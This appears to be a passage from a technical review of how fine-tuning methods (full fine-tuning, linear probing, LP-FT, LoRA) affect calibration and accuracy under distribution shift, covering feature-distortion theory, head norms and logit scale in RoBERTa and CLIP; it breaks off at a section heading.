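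LoRA can also make calibration under shift worse than it was without fine-tuning. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about chest X-rays, tuned on one collection of images and tested on another. Without tuning, it had an accuracy of 78.7% and an ECE of 15.9 points on the second collection. LoRA in all 34 layers lowered accuracy to 66.2% and raised ECE to 26.9 points. With LoRA in selected layers only, accuracy was 91.4% and ECE was between about 10 and 13 points. Even that result depends on the random seed, with accuracy on the second collection ranging from 52% to 92% across adapters trained from different seeds.

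## Why fine-tuning distorts pretrained features: the two-layer linear model

He et al. (2023) attributed the overconfidence of fully fine-tuned RoBERTa to damage to its pretrained features. Kumar et al. (2022) had already proved that full fine-tuning can do such damage, using a network simple enough to analyse exactly. They studied accuracy on shifted data and did not measure calibration. However, the mechanism they found can also affect calibration, because it can make the model's outputs too large or too small on unfamiliar inputs, and the size of a classifier's logits determines its confidence.

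### The model and its assumptions

The network computes $f(x) = v^\top B x$. The matrix $B$ turns an input of $d$ numbers into $k$ features, and the head $v$ combines the features into one number, with no nonlinear step in between. The task is regression, and training minimises the squared error. The correct output is exactly $v_\star^\top B_\star x$, where $B_\star$ and $v_\star$ are the ideal features and head.

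Kumar and colleagues assume that the pretrained features $B_0$ are good, meaning that they lie within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the ideal ones, apart from a rotation that the head can undo. They also assume that the training inputs vary only within a subspace $S$, while out-of-distribution inputs also vary in directions outside it. Pencil sketches, for example, don't vary in colour. To illustrate the scale, they suggest 10,000 input dimensions, 5,000 dimensions for $S$, and 100 features.

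Each step of gradient descent changes $B$ by a sum of terms, one per training example, each a multiple of $v x_i^\top$. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $x_i^\top u = 0$, so the step leaves the features $Bu$ unchanged even though it changes the features of the training inputs. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) derived the same result for a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy instead of squared loss, using an approximation that holds while the weights stay close to their starting values.

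### An example with one feature

In a simple example, each input is a pair of numbers, $(x_1, x_2)$, and the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$. The network has a single feature and a head $v$, so its prediction is $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$. Pretraining has produced the perfect feature, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so fine-tuning only needs to learn $v = 1$. The training set contains only the input $(1, 0)$, with the correct output 1. The input $(0, 1)$ is out-of-distribution.

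On the training input the network predicts $vb_1$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change as follows:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2(vb_1 - 1)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = -2(vb_1 - 1)\,v, \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays constant during training. Training stops when $vb_1 = 1$, and these two conditions determine the final weights.

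If the head starts at 0, then $v^2 - b_1^2 = -1$ throughout training, which ends at $b_1 = 1.27$ and $v = 0.79$. The prediction for (1, 0) is now correct. But $b_2$ is still 1, so the network predicts 0.79 for the unseen input (0, 1), when the correct output is 1. If the head starts at 3, training ends at $b_1 = 0.35$ and $v = 2.85$, and the prediction for (0, 1) is 2.85. Both networks fit the training data perfectly, but fine-tuning has distorted a feature that was perfect before.

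Linear probing holds $b_1$ at 1, so the only head that fits the training input is $v = 1$, which also fits every other input. Full fine-tuning that starts from this head changes nothing, because the training error is already zero.

Stopping early would not have helped the first network. Its head rises from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches 1. A head of 1 would require $b_1 = 1.41$, because $v^2 - b_1^2$ must stay at −1, and the prediction on the training input would then be 1.41 instead of 1.

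### The theorem and its limits

The general proof rests on the same conflict. The features of inputs perpendicular to $S$ never change, so the network can be right about those inputs only if its head comes close to the ideal head. But the head and the features move together. (In general, the conserved quantity is the matrix $vv^\top - BB^\top$.) A head that travels a long way to reach the ideal one therefore changes the features of the training inputs a good deal as well, and the predictions for those inputs go wrong. Some inputs get a wrong answer in either case, and the theorem gives a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error at every moment of training:

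$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} \;-\; \epsilon\right).$$

$L_{\text{ood}}$ is the mean squared error on out-of-distribution inputs, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the mean square of those inputs in the direction where it is smallest. The cosine measures how strongly directions outside $S$ can activate the pretrained features. It is zero if some combination of features responds only to directions in $S$. The vector $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ is the ideal network written as a single layer. The most important term is $\varphi$, which measures how far the starting head $v_0$ is from the ideal one:

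$$\varphi^2 = \bigl|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\bigr|.$$

Starting with a head of zeros or random numbers usually makes $\varphi$ large. In the example where the head starts at 0, rescaling the feature to length one, as the theorem requires, gives a bound of 0.24 and an actual root-mean-square error of 0.38. The theorem also requires a third input dimension, but adding one changes neither number. With poor pretrained features, the bound is useless because $\epsilon$ exceeds the first term.

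Kumar and colleagues also compare linear probing with full fine-tuning. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's out-of-distribution error becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. In-distribution, full fine-tuning does better whenever the features are slightly wrong, because it can adjust them until some head fits the data exactly.

LP-FT should combine these strengths, since it starts full fine-tuning from a head with a small $\varphi$. The proof covers only perfect pretrained features, where LP-FT has no out-of-distribution error at any time. The result is weak because linear probing alone also has no out-of-distribution error in that case. Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a first cut.

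LP-FT may protect features less well when pretraining missed a feature the task requires. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a nonlinear network that has all the features it needs except one. Probing then gives the old features distorted weights in the head to make up for the missing one. When fine-tuning learns the new feature, those weights have to change again, and the old features change with them. In a simulation with 20 old features and 4,000 training examples, LP-FT eventually distorted the old features about as much as full fine-tuning did. Training the head much faster than the features largely preserved the old features, as did penalising movement of the hidden weights away from their pretrained values, which is similar to one of the RoBERTa methods.

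The initial weight sizes in the two layers matter beyond the one-feature example. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analysed linear networks in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights, one per layer. The relative scale of the layers' weights before pretraining did not affect the function learned in pretraining, but it did affect fine-tuning. Networks with smaller initial weights in the earlier layer could both reuse and refine their features. Two pretrained models that behave identically can therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning method.

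### Accuracy on ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues then tested the predictions on real image classifiers, mostly ResNet-50 networks pretrained without labels or taken from CLIP. They trained on six datasets and tested on ten shifted ones, using only in-distribution data to choose the settings. The table gives percent accuracy on six of the shifted datasets, and the other four are test sets for a CLIP model trained on ImageNet.

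| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17, new species | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet, sketches to other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
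| Average of all ten shifts | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Average in-distribution (six datasets) | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

Full fine-tuning was 2 points more accurate than linear probing in-distribution and 7 points less accurate out of distribution. LP-FT beat full fine-tuning by about 1 point in-distribution and 10 points out of distribution. DomainNet alone accounts for a third of the 7-point gap. Its training set has only about 20,000 images, and full fine-tuning was worse than linear probing even on in-distribution sketches (84.5% against 89.4%), so feature distortion may not be the only problem there.

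The exceptions fit the theory fairly well. Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which both closely replicate the original data collection. It also won on Living-17 (71% against 66% on the new species) when Kumar and colleagues used a weaker pretrained network. Ordinary overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole gap in the other cases, because linear probing still led by 67.1% to 61.3% when they chose the stopping point and learning rate by out-of-distribution accuracy.

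The direct evidence for uneven distortion is weaker. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The out-of-distribution features moved less, as predicted, but only by 11%, whereas in the linear model the features of perpendicular inputs do not move at all. LP-FT moved both sets by about 0.001. The experiments show quite convincingly that a good starting head limits feature change and helps accuracy, but they are less convincing on whether the unevenness of the change causes the harm.

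### What distortion could do to confidence

The one-feature example can also illustrate how distortion might affect calibration, although Kumar and colleagues don't make this claim. If the output is the difference between two logits and the correct difference is $x_1 + x_2$, then the correct difference is 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 73% of examples at each point belong to the first class. If the training labels at (1, 0) are split in this proportion, cross-entropy is lowest at a logit difference of 1. Gradient flow still conserves $v^2 - b_1^2$, so training ends at the same weights as before.

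On the unseen input, confidence is 69% for the network whose head started at 0 and 95% for the one whose head started at 3. Both predict the first class, which is correct 73% of the time, so their signed gaps are −4 and +21 points. Distortion has given both networks the wrong output scale on this input, and the starting head determines whether they are underconfident or overconfident.

Keeping the features intact does not guarantee calibration either. Suppose that all the training examples at (1, 0) belong to the first class. Cross-entropy then keeps falling as the logits grow, so suppose also that we stop training when the logit difference on the training input reaches 4, which gives a confidence of 98%. Linear probing reaches this point with $v = 4$, and its confidence on the unseen input is also 98%. Full fine-tuning from a head of 0 reaches it by increasing both weights, with $v = 1.88$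 and $b_1 = 2.13$, and its confidence on the unseen input is 87%. Both confidences on the unseen input are above the correct 73%, but full fine-tuning is closer even though it distorts the feature.

A general claim about calibration would need several assumptions beyond those in the theorem. The outputs would have to be logits, and the errors would have to affect the differences between them. The claim would also depend on how often each answer is right on the new data, which the theorem's noiseless outputs do not provide. Squared error does not distinguish outputs that are too large from those that are too small, so predicting overconfidence requires further assumptions about the starting head and the directions in which the new inputs vary. If the training classes are perfectly separable, the claim would also need a stopping rule or a penalty on large weights.

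### Does less distortion go with better calibration?

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, measured feature distortion and calibration on CIFAR-10, DomainNet and Living-17. They applied the three methods to ResNet-50 networks, pretrained with CLIP for DomainNet and on ImageNet without labels for the other two datasets, and averaged the results over three runs. They measured distortion with a similarity score between the features before and after training, where 1 means no change, and calibration with the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. This error resembles ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

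| Dataset | Method | Feature similarity | Shifted accuracy (%) | In-distribution RMS error (points) | Shifted RMS error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probing | 1.00 | 81.9 | 4.1 | 13.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LP-FT | 0.79 | 86.8 | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | 87.5 | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| Living-17 | Linear probing | 1.00 | 81.2 | 6.9 | 8.8 |
| Living-17 | LP-FT | 0.99 | 82.6 | 2.2 | 12.6 |
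| Living-17 | Full fine-tuning | 0.78 | 71.7 | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| DomainNet | Linear probing | 1.00 | 80.1 | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| DomainNet | LP-FT | 0.92 | 79.9 | 4.3 | 19.8 |
| DomainNet | Full fine-tuning | 0.61 | 45.2 | 16.3 | 44.0 |

(For DomainNet the shifted errors come from the detailed results in the appendix. The main results give 7.4, 11.0 and 36.2 points, which match the appendix's figures for corrupted sketches. The order of the methods is the same.)

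Less feature distortion went with better calibration only on DomainNet. On CIFAR-10, the more a method distorted the features, the better calibrated it was. On Living-17, full fine-tuning had the lowest calibration error under shift, although it distorted the features most and was 11 points less accurate than LP-FT.

The Living-17 result probably reflects two errors that offset each other. Full fine-tuning had an in-distribution accuracy of 95%, so its mean confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 5 points. Its calibration error of 11.3 points therefore most likely means that it was underconfident. The shift to new species may then have offset some of this underconfidence, as in the recent ImageNet models that Hekler and colleagues tested. LP-FT was well calibrated in-distribution, so it had no comparable underconfidence to offset the effect of the shift.

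DomainNet is a poor test for a different reason. Full fine-tuning correctly classified only 76% of in-distribution sketches, against 89% for linear probing, so it was a bad classifier even without distribution shift. Trivedi and colleagues also used a learning rate for full fine-tuning 1,000 times higher than in the second stage of LP-FT, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to the starting head.

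CIFAR-10 is the cleanest of the three comparisons because all the methods worked reasonably well in-distribution. But the result does not hold for a larger ResNet-101 pretrained by a different method. On that network, linear probing had the lowest RMS error under shift (7.0 points), followed by LP-FT (9.7) and full fine-tuning (11.5).

Even for a single model, the ranking of the three methods depends on the shift. LP-FT had the lowest RMS error, 5.3 points, on Living-17 photographs with 15 common kinds of corruption, such as noise or blur, but the highest on photographs of new species. The features had changed by the same amount in both cases, so distortion alone cannot explain the difference.

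*Exploring the Design of Adaptation Protocols for Improved Generalization* (2022), an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, suggested that good calibration may even require some extra distortion. On CIFAR-10 it reported RMS errors of 13.7 points for full fine-tuning, 17.0 for linear probing and 21.7 for LP-FT. Data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, made as much difference as the choice of method. It reduced the error to 8.2 points for full fine-tuning, and to 11.9 for LP-FT when applied in its second stage.

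*Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) also suggests that a moderate amount of change can be better than less. During fine-tuning, the average distance between the tuned model's logits and those of the original CLIP grew, while ECE first fell and then rose. The early improvement was largest on classes left out of training, although that is a different kind of shift from a new source of images.

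Trivedi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that fine-tuned networks take shortcuts in addition to distorting features. They joined each CIFAR-10 picture to a handwritten digit that matched its class in at least 95% of training examples, then tested on new pictures with mostly random digits. At a 95% match, full fine-tuning reached 60% accuracy, linear probing 79% and LP-FT 84%. Full fine-tuning evidently relied on the digits, which may explain some of its lost accuracy. Shortcuts can hardly explain the calibration results, though, since full fine-tuning was the method most prone to them and was still the best calibrated on two of the three real datasets.

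To improve the probe, they trained the head on slightly perturbed features or averaged 20 heads, leaving the pretrained layers unchanged. On CIFAR-10, this cut the RMS calibration error of linear probing under shift from 13.0 points to between 6.3 and 7.2. When they fine-tuned the whole network from these heads, the error was between 7.6 and 8.2 points, compared with 11.4 for ordinary LP-FT, although the features had moved about as far. On Living-17, the same changes made almost no difference. At least on CIFAR-10, therefore, much of the calibration error came from the head. They had trained it for 200 epochs, and long probing with cross-entropy tends to enlarge a head's weights.

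## RoBERTa with a probed head: how logit scale drives confidence

The CIFAR-10 results of Trivedi and colleagues suggest that a poorly trained head can spoil calibration even when the features are good. Tomihari and Sato found a related problem in RoBERTa in 2024 while studying why LP-FT changes the features less than full fine-tuning does. Linear probing makes the head's weights much larger, which partly explains the smaller feature changes but can also make the model overconfident.

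Tripling all the head's weights raises a logit difference of 1 to 3, and the two-class confidence from 0.73 to 0.95, without changing the predicted class. The usual measure of a head's size is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

### Two ways to change a logit

A classifier computes its logits as $f(x) = Vg(x) + b$, where $g(x)$ is the features, $V$ the head's weights and $b$ a constant for each class. A step of gradient descent changes both the head and the layers that compute the features. If the step is small, the two effects on the logits simply add up:

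$$\Delta f(x) = \eta \sum_i \bigl[\,(g(x)^\top g(x_i) + 1)\,I \;+\; V K(x,x_i) V^\top\,\bigr]\,\delta_i .$$

The sum runs over the training examples and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The error $\delta_i$ is the label minus the predicted probabilities. For a two-class example whose correct class has a predicted probability of 0.7, $\delta_i$ is (0.3, −0.3). $K(x, x_i)$ measures how much a step on example $x_i$ moves the features of $x$.

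The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the head while the features stay fixed, and it is the only term in linear probing. The second is the effect of changing the features while the head stays fixed. The features themselves change by

$$\Delta g(x) = \eta \sum_i K(x,x_i)\, V^\top \delta_i .$$

The head's weights appear once in this formula and twice in the second term of the previous one. If the head is ten times as large, one step therefore moves the features ten times as far, and this movement changes the logits a hundred times as much. The same change in logits then needs only about a tenth of the feature movement.

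Suppose there is one feature with value 1, $K$ is 1, and $\eta\delta$ is 0.01. If we ignore the constant $b$, a step changes the feature by $0.01v$ and the logit by $0.01(1 + v^2)$, where $v$ is the head's weight. For each unit of change in the logit, the feature moves by 0.5 when $v = 1$ and by about 0.1 when $v = 10$.

Tomihari and Sato calculated both terms for RoBERTa on RTE, where the model judges whether one text follows from another. Feature movement accounted for 21% of the change in logits at the start of full fine-tuning, compared with 99% after linear probing. Yet the features moved an average distance of only 3.3 in LP-FT, compared with 21.2 in full fine-tuning at the same learning rate. LP-FT moved the features less on all 12 datasets measured.

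A probed head also makes better predictions, so the errors $\delta_i$ are smaller and fine-tuning has less to correct. To separate this effect from that of head size, they rescaled the starting head over a range from 0.1 to 100 and then fine-tuned the whole model. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, even when the head was random, which is good evidence that head size itself matters. Measuring ECE in these runs would have tested the link with confidence just as directly, but they did not do so.

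The formulas describe a single small step, which is a poor approximation to full fine-tuning. On RTE, most of the first step's effect came from the head, but by the end of training the features had changed a lot and the head's norm had hardly changed.

### Why cross-entropy enlarges the head

Suppose a probe has found the best direction for its weights and only their overall size, $s$, is still free. In a two-class task, let $m$ be the logit difference in favour of the correct class when $s = 1$. The cross-entropy loss on that example is $\log(1 + e^{-sm})$, and its slope with respect to $s$ is

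$$-\frac{m}{1 + e^{sm}} .$$

Increasing $s$ reduces the loss on examples the probe classifies correctly, where $m$ is positive, and increases it on misclassified ones. If the probe gets 90 of 100 training examples right, and $m$ is 1 for those and −1 for the others, the two effects balance at $s = 2.2$, where confidence is 90%. With 99 right, they balance at $s = 4.6$, where confidence is 99%. With all 100 right, increasing $s$ always reduces the loss, so the weights keep growing until training stops or a penalty on large weights limits them.

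In this simplified case, training with cross-entropy matches the model's confidence to its accuracy on the training set. Accuracy is usually lower on new examples, and lower still on data from a new source, so the model is overconfident there. In *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP*, too, accuracy on the training classes stayed nearly constant during the late rise in ECE.

Head norms rose during probing, full fine-tuning and LoRA, but by far the most during probing. Tomihari and Sato's first explanation is that full fine-tuning can fit the training examples almost perfectly, after which the errors are close to zero and nothing drives the head to grow. A probe usually can't fit them that well, so the remaining errors keep pushing its head to grow. This explanation is incomplete, because misclassified examples also push the norm down, as in the case with 90 of 100 right. Their second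 explanation is more convincing. Only the head can change during probing, so it has to produce all the differences between logits by itself.

Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa's feature vectors for different RTE examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, or an angle of about 5 degrees. A head needs large weights to turn such small differences between feature vectors into useful differences between logits. A large head norm after probing therefore does not by itself mean that the logits are large.

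### Head norm and calibration on RTE

The table compares four methods on RTE, which has 2,241 training and 277 test examples. LP-LoRA trains a LoRA adapter after linear probing. The pretrained model's untrained head had a norm of 0.78.

| Method | Head norm | Feature movement | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | ECE after temperature scaling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.78 | 21.2 | 74.7 | 21.16 | 5.13 |
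| LP-FT | 31.0 | 3.3 | 76.8 | 21.72 | 5.48 |
| LoRA | 1.21 | 15.1 | 72.9 | 11.92 | 6.17 |
| LP-LoRA | 31.0 | 3.9 | 74.1 | 18.14 | 5.72 |

Linear probing alone also ended with a head norm of 31.0, so fine-tuning the whole model afterwards left the size of the head as it was. (The feature movements come from a separate set of runs, in which the norm after probing was 28.6.)

Tomihari and Sato conclude that the large head norm can harm calibration, but full fine-tuning was just as badly calibrated with a head norm 40 times smaller. Its large logits must have come from the features. If the features move by 21 in the most effective direction, a head with a norm of 0.78 can change the logit difference by up to 23, and a difference of 4 already gives a confidence of 98%. The large head produced almost the same overconfidence with only small changes in the features.

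Temperature scaling can't show whether the head or the features made the logits large, because in both cases dividing the logits by a number has the same effect as dividing the head's weights and biases by it. It lowered ECE by 16.0 points for full fine-tuning and by 16.2 for LP-FT, a difference well within the variation between runs. The four results after temperature scaling are also too close to rank. With 277 examples in about eight bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 4 or 5 points by chance.

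The maximum calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin, may be stronger evidence for the role of the head. Temperature scaling reduced it from 64 points to 14 for LP-FT and from 53 to 26 for full fine-tuning. However, this measure can depend on a bin with only a handful of examples.

The two LoRA results are better evidence that probing can raise confidence. Probing the head before LoRA raised ECE from 11.9 points to 18.1, while accuracy changed by only about 1 point. If both models were overconfident in every bin, mean confidence rose from about 85% to 92%. Starting from a probed head thus removed most of LoRA's calibration advantage over full fine-tuning, which fits the earlier suspicion that LoRA's lower ECE on some tasks comes from smaller logits.

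According to the formulas, LoRA's first step differs from that of full fine-tuning in only one way: LoRA multiplies the feature-moving term by a roughly constant factor. This factor depends on the rank and the size of the adapter's random starting weights. On RTE, it was so small that feature movement contributed 0.05% of the first change in logits. Starting from a probed head raised that share to 19%. LoRA made up for some of the difference with a learning rate 100 times that of full fine-tuning.

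### The other in-distribution datasets

The RTE results are all for in-distribution data and come from only 277 examples. The paper's appendix adds seven more in-distribution datasets. It is useful to compare the ECE on each with the error rate, because a model that was 100% confident in every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate. The five datasets in the table cover inference (CB), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC), film reviews (SST-2) and paraphrases (MRPC).

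| Dataset | Test examples | Head norm, LP-FT | Error rate, full fine-tuning (%) | ECE, full fine-tuning (points) | Error rate, LP-FT (%) | ECE, LP-FT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 57 | 33.5 | 18.6 | 15.60 | 15.4 | 13.93 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 12.7 | 21.3 | 13.63 | 21.0 | 18.93 |
| WiC | 638 | 32.5 | 34.1 | 25.88 | 33.9 | 29.47 |
| SST-2 | 872 | 109 | 7.6 | 4.61 | 5.5 | 5.67 |
| MRPC | 408 | 11.2 | 11.9 | 10.71 | 12.4 | 10.35 |

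BoolQ is the most informative dataset because it has by far the largest test set. The two methods were equally accurate there, but LP-FT's ECE was 5.3 points higher. Its ECE was about nine tenths of its error rate, compared with under two thirds for full fine-tuning. LP-FT's ECE was also closer to its error rate than full fine-tuning's was on CB, WiC, SST-2 and RTE, with MRPC as the exception. Probing first seems to make a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa somewhat more overconfident, and the RTE figures alone understate this effect.

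The increase in ECE is not clearly related to the head norm. SST-2 had the largest norm, 109, but LP-FT's ECE was only 1 point higher than full fine-tuning's. The increase could hardly have been larger, because the model's confidence was already close to 100% on nearly every answer. BoolQ had one of the smallest norms and the largest increase.

On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, the two methods started with similar ECEs (15.1 points for full fine-tuning and 15.7 for LP-FT), but temperature scaling reduced full fine-tuning's to 4.5 and LP-FT's only to 9.5. The best single temperature had already corrected for logits that were too large overall, so they cannot explain LP-FT's remaining calibration error.

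WSC, where the model has to decide what a pronoun refers to, is a different kind of exception. Every method averaged 63.46% accuracy, the same as always giving the more common answer. Probing evidently extracted nothing useful from the features, and the penalty on large weights shrank the probe's norm from 0.8 to 0.0002. LP-FT's ECE of 6.4 points on WSC equals its maximum calibration error, so all its predictions fell into one bin.

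Probing raised the ECE of LoRA on all eight datasets. The comparisons on SST-2, MRPC and WSC are weak evidence, however, because plain LoRA's reported accuracy on them is no better than always choosing the more common answer. On the other five, the increases ranged from 1.9 points on CB to 6.2 on RTE.

### What happens on shifted data

Tomihari and Sato trained RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of 3,000 Amazon reviews, then tested it on three sentiment datasets from other sources. They report accuracy and feature changes on this shifted data, but not calibration.

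| Method | Amazon accuracy (%) | DynaSent accuracy (%) | SemEval accuracy (%) | SST-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7 | 44.3 | 52.2 | 72.5 |
| LP-FT | 88.9 | 45.4 | 52.0 | 73.8 |
| LoRA | 86.1 | 46.7 | 55.3 | 72.9 |
| LP-LoRA | 88.2 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 72.3 |

Every method was about half as accurate on DynaSent as on Amazon. A model whose confidence stayed near its Amazon level would have a signed gap of 40 points or more on DynaSent. The methods differ in accuracy by at most 7 points on any shifted dataset, so any large difference in calibration between them would have to come mainly from confidence, which the paper does not report.

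The head norm was 121 after LP-FT, compared with 0.95 after full fine-tuning. The features of shifted examples moved about as far as those of Amazon reviews. In full fine-tuning they moved 16.8 to 18.4, compared with 19.4 for Amazon reviews, and in LP-FT they moved 1.9 to 2.5, compared with 2.3. The distortion was much more even than in the linear model, as it was for the images that Kumar and colleagues tested. If feature movement raises confidence on Amazon reviews, it may well do so on the shifted examples too.

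The closest evidence on logit scale under shift comes from CLIP. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) compared the original model with versions that had new text prompts or small added layers. These methods leave CLIP's weights frozen, and most learn from a few labelled images. The methods improved accuracy but made calibration on out-of-distribution images much worse.

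In the badly calibrated models, the norm of the logits fell, but their range, the distance between the largest and the smallest logit, rose. The fall in norm need not contradict the idea that large logits cause overconfidence, since adding 5 to every logit can raise the norm without changing any of the probabilities. In two-class tasks like RTE, the range determines confidence. With more classes, it is only a rough guide because confidence also depends on the logits in between.

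Murugesan and colleagues then rescaled each image's logits to match the range the original CLIP gave for that image. This works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each image, and it needs no labels from the new source. Calibration error fell on the shifted test sets, and accuracy was largely unchanged. The result supports the view that the adapted models' logits were too far apart, although it comes from small additions to a frozen model, not full fine-tuning.

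### Other ways to start the head

In *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) tried stages between a random head and a fully trained probe by probing for up to 200 epochs before fine-tuning the whole network. They mostly used image classifiers and measured accuracy, so the effects on calibration must be inferred from their results.

Their analysis starts from the same errors $\delta_i$. A head that is still often wrong leaves large errors, which move the features a good deal once full fine-tuning starts, while a head that already fits the training set leaves only small ones. They proved that, in a linear model, longer probing always reduces how far the features move. The feature vectors, however, are longest after a moderate amount of probing.

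These results imply that logit scale depends on how the head is initialized. Ordinary random heads start with small weights, so full fine-tuning has to produce large logits mainly through the features, as it did on RTE. A random head also changes direction quickly early in training, which pushes the features in inconsistent directions. Brief probing gives a moderately large head, and fine-tuning then stretches the features in roughly their old directions, which increases the logits further. After long probing, the head is large and the features hardly move. Ren and colleagues also found that the head norm changes little during fine-tuning, so the head tends to keep the size it reached during probing.

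Accuracy was usually highest after an intermediate amount of probing. For a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels and fine-tuned to recognise 102 kinds of flowers, accuracy was 77.0% with a random head, 84.9% after 200 epochs of probing and 86.8% with the number of epochs chosen on validation data. For a network pretrained on the small images of CIFAR-10, the figures were 60.7%, 44.0% and 63.7%. Its features suited the flowers poorly, and long probing apparently kept the network from changing them enough. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the advice to stop probing before the head has converged.

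Stopping early should also limit the head's growth, but these experiments did not test whether it lowers ECE. Fine-tuning could undo the benefit, because it keeps minimising cross-entropy and can enlarge the logits by changing the features.

Label smoothing limits the head's logits more directly. With ten classes and target probabilities of 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each other class, the loss is lowest at a logit difference of 4.5, so training does not push the logits to grow without limit. Ren and colleagues used smoothed labels only while probing and ordinary labels afterwards. On STL-10, with a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet data, this raised accuracy from 97.6% to 97.9% and moved the features further.

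The reverse order, probing with ordinary labels and then fine-tuning with smoothed ones, worked worse. Accuracy was 97.0%, and the features moved even further. The probed head was already more confident than the smoothed labels allowed, so fine-tuning had to reduce the logits, and it evidently did so partly by changing the features. Using fine-tuning to correct a head whose logits are too large may therefore cause some of the distortion that probing was meant to prevent.

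*Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) initializes the classification heads of large language models in two ways. For the base versions of Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, it uses small random weights so that both classes start with equal probability. For the instruction-tuned versions, it copies the rows of the old output layer for the words that name the classes. The copied heads start with the logit scale the model learned for predicting words, which may not suit the new task.

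CLIP's text network produces its zero-shot head without training on the task. A class's logit is the cosine similarity between its text vector and the image's feature vector, divided by a temperature learned in pretraining. This temperature is about 0.01 in the released models, so a difference of 0.01 in cosine similarity gives a logit difference of 1. As long as the model rescales the vectors to length one, lengthening them has no effect, but training can still increase the logit differences by changing the vectors' directions.

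*Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure of freezing such a head and fine-tuning only the image network. Because the head's weights are fixed, any increase in logit scale has to come from the image features.

A network without a text encoder can use the average feature vector of each class's training images as that class's head weights, as *Meta-Learning Hyperparameters for Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) does. The size of the features then determines the size of the head weights, and cross-entropy has no effect on it. If all feature vectors were twice as long, the head weights would also double, and the logits would be four times as large.

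## CLIP on ImageNet: full fine-tuning, LP-FT and contrastive fine-tuning

CLIP can classify images before fine-tuning, using a head from its text network, so one can compare the calibration of each fine-tuned model with that of the pretrained model on the same test images. This comparison is not possible for RoBERTa, which cannot classify anything until someone has trained a head for it.

### How CLIP classifies without fine-tuning

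CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image network and a text network that turn images and texts into vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on a very large collection of captioned images from the web. For each image in a training batch, the model compared the image with every caption in the batch and gave each caption a probability of being the right one. The loss, called a contrastive loss, was the cross-entropy for the right caption plus the same loss for picking the right image for each caption. Like RoBERTa's prediction of hidden words, this task rewards accurate probabilities, and there is too much data to memorise.

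The zero-shot head works the same way, with one sentence per class in place of the captions. Suppose an image's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.30 to "a photo of a dog", 0.28 to "a photo of a wolf" and 0.25 to "a photo of a cat". Dividing these by CLIP's temperature of about 0.01 gives logits of 30, 28 and 25, which correspond to probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 1%.

In practice, people write several sentences per class and average their vectors. Full fine-tuning usually starts with these averages as the weights of the classification head, then trains the head and the image network with cross-entropy, without the text network.

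### Six models on five shifted test sets

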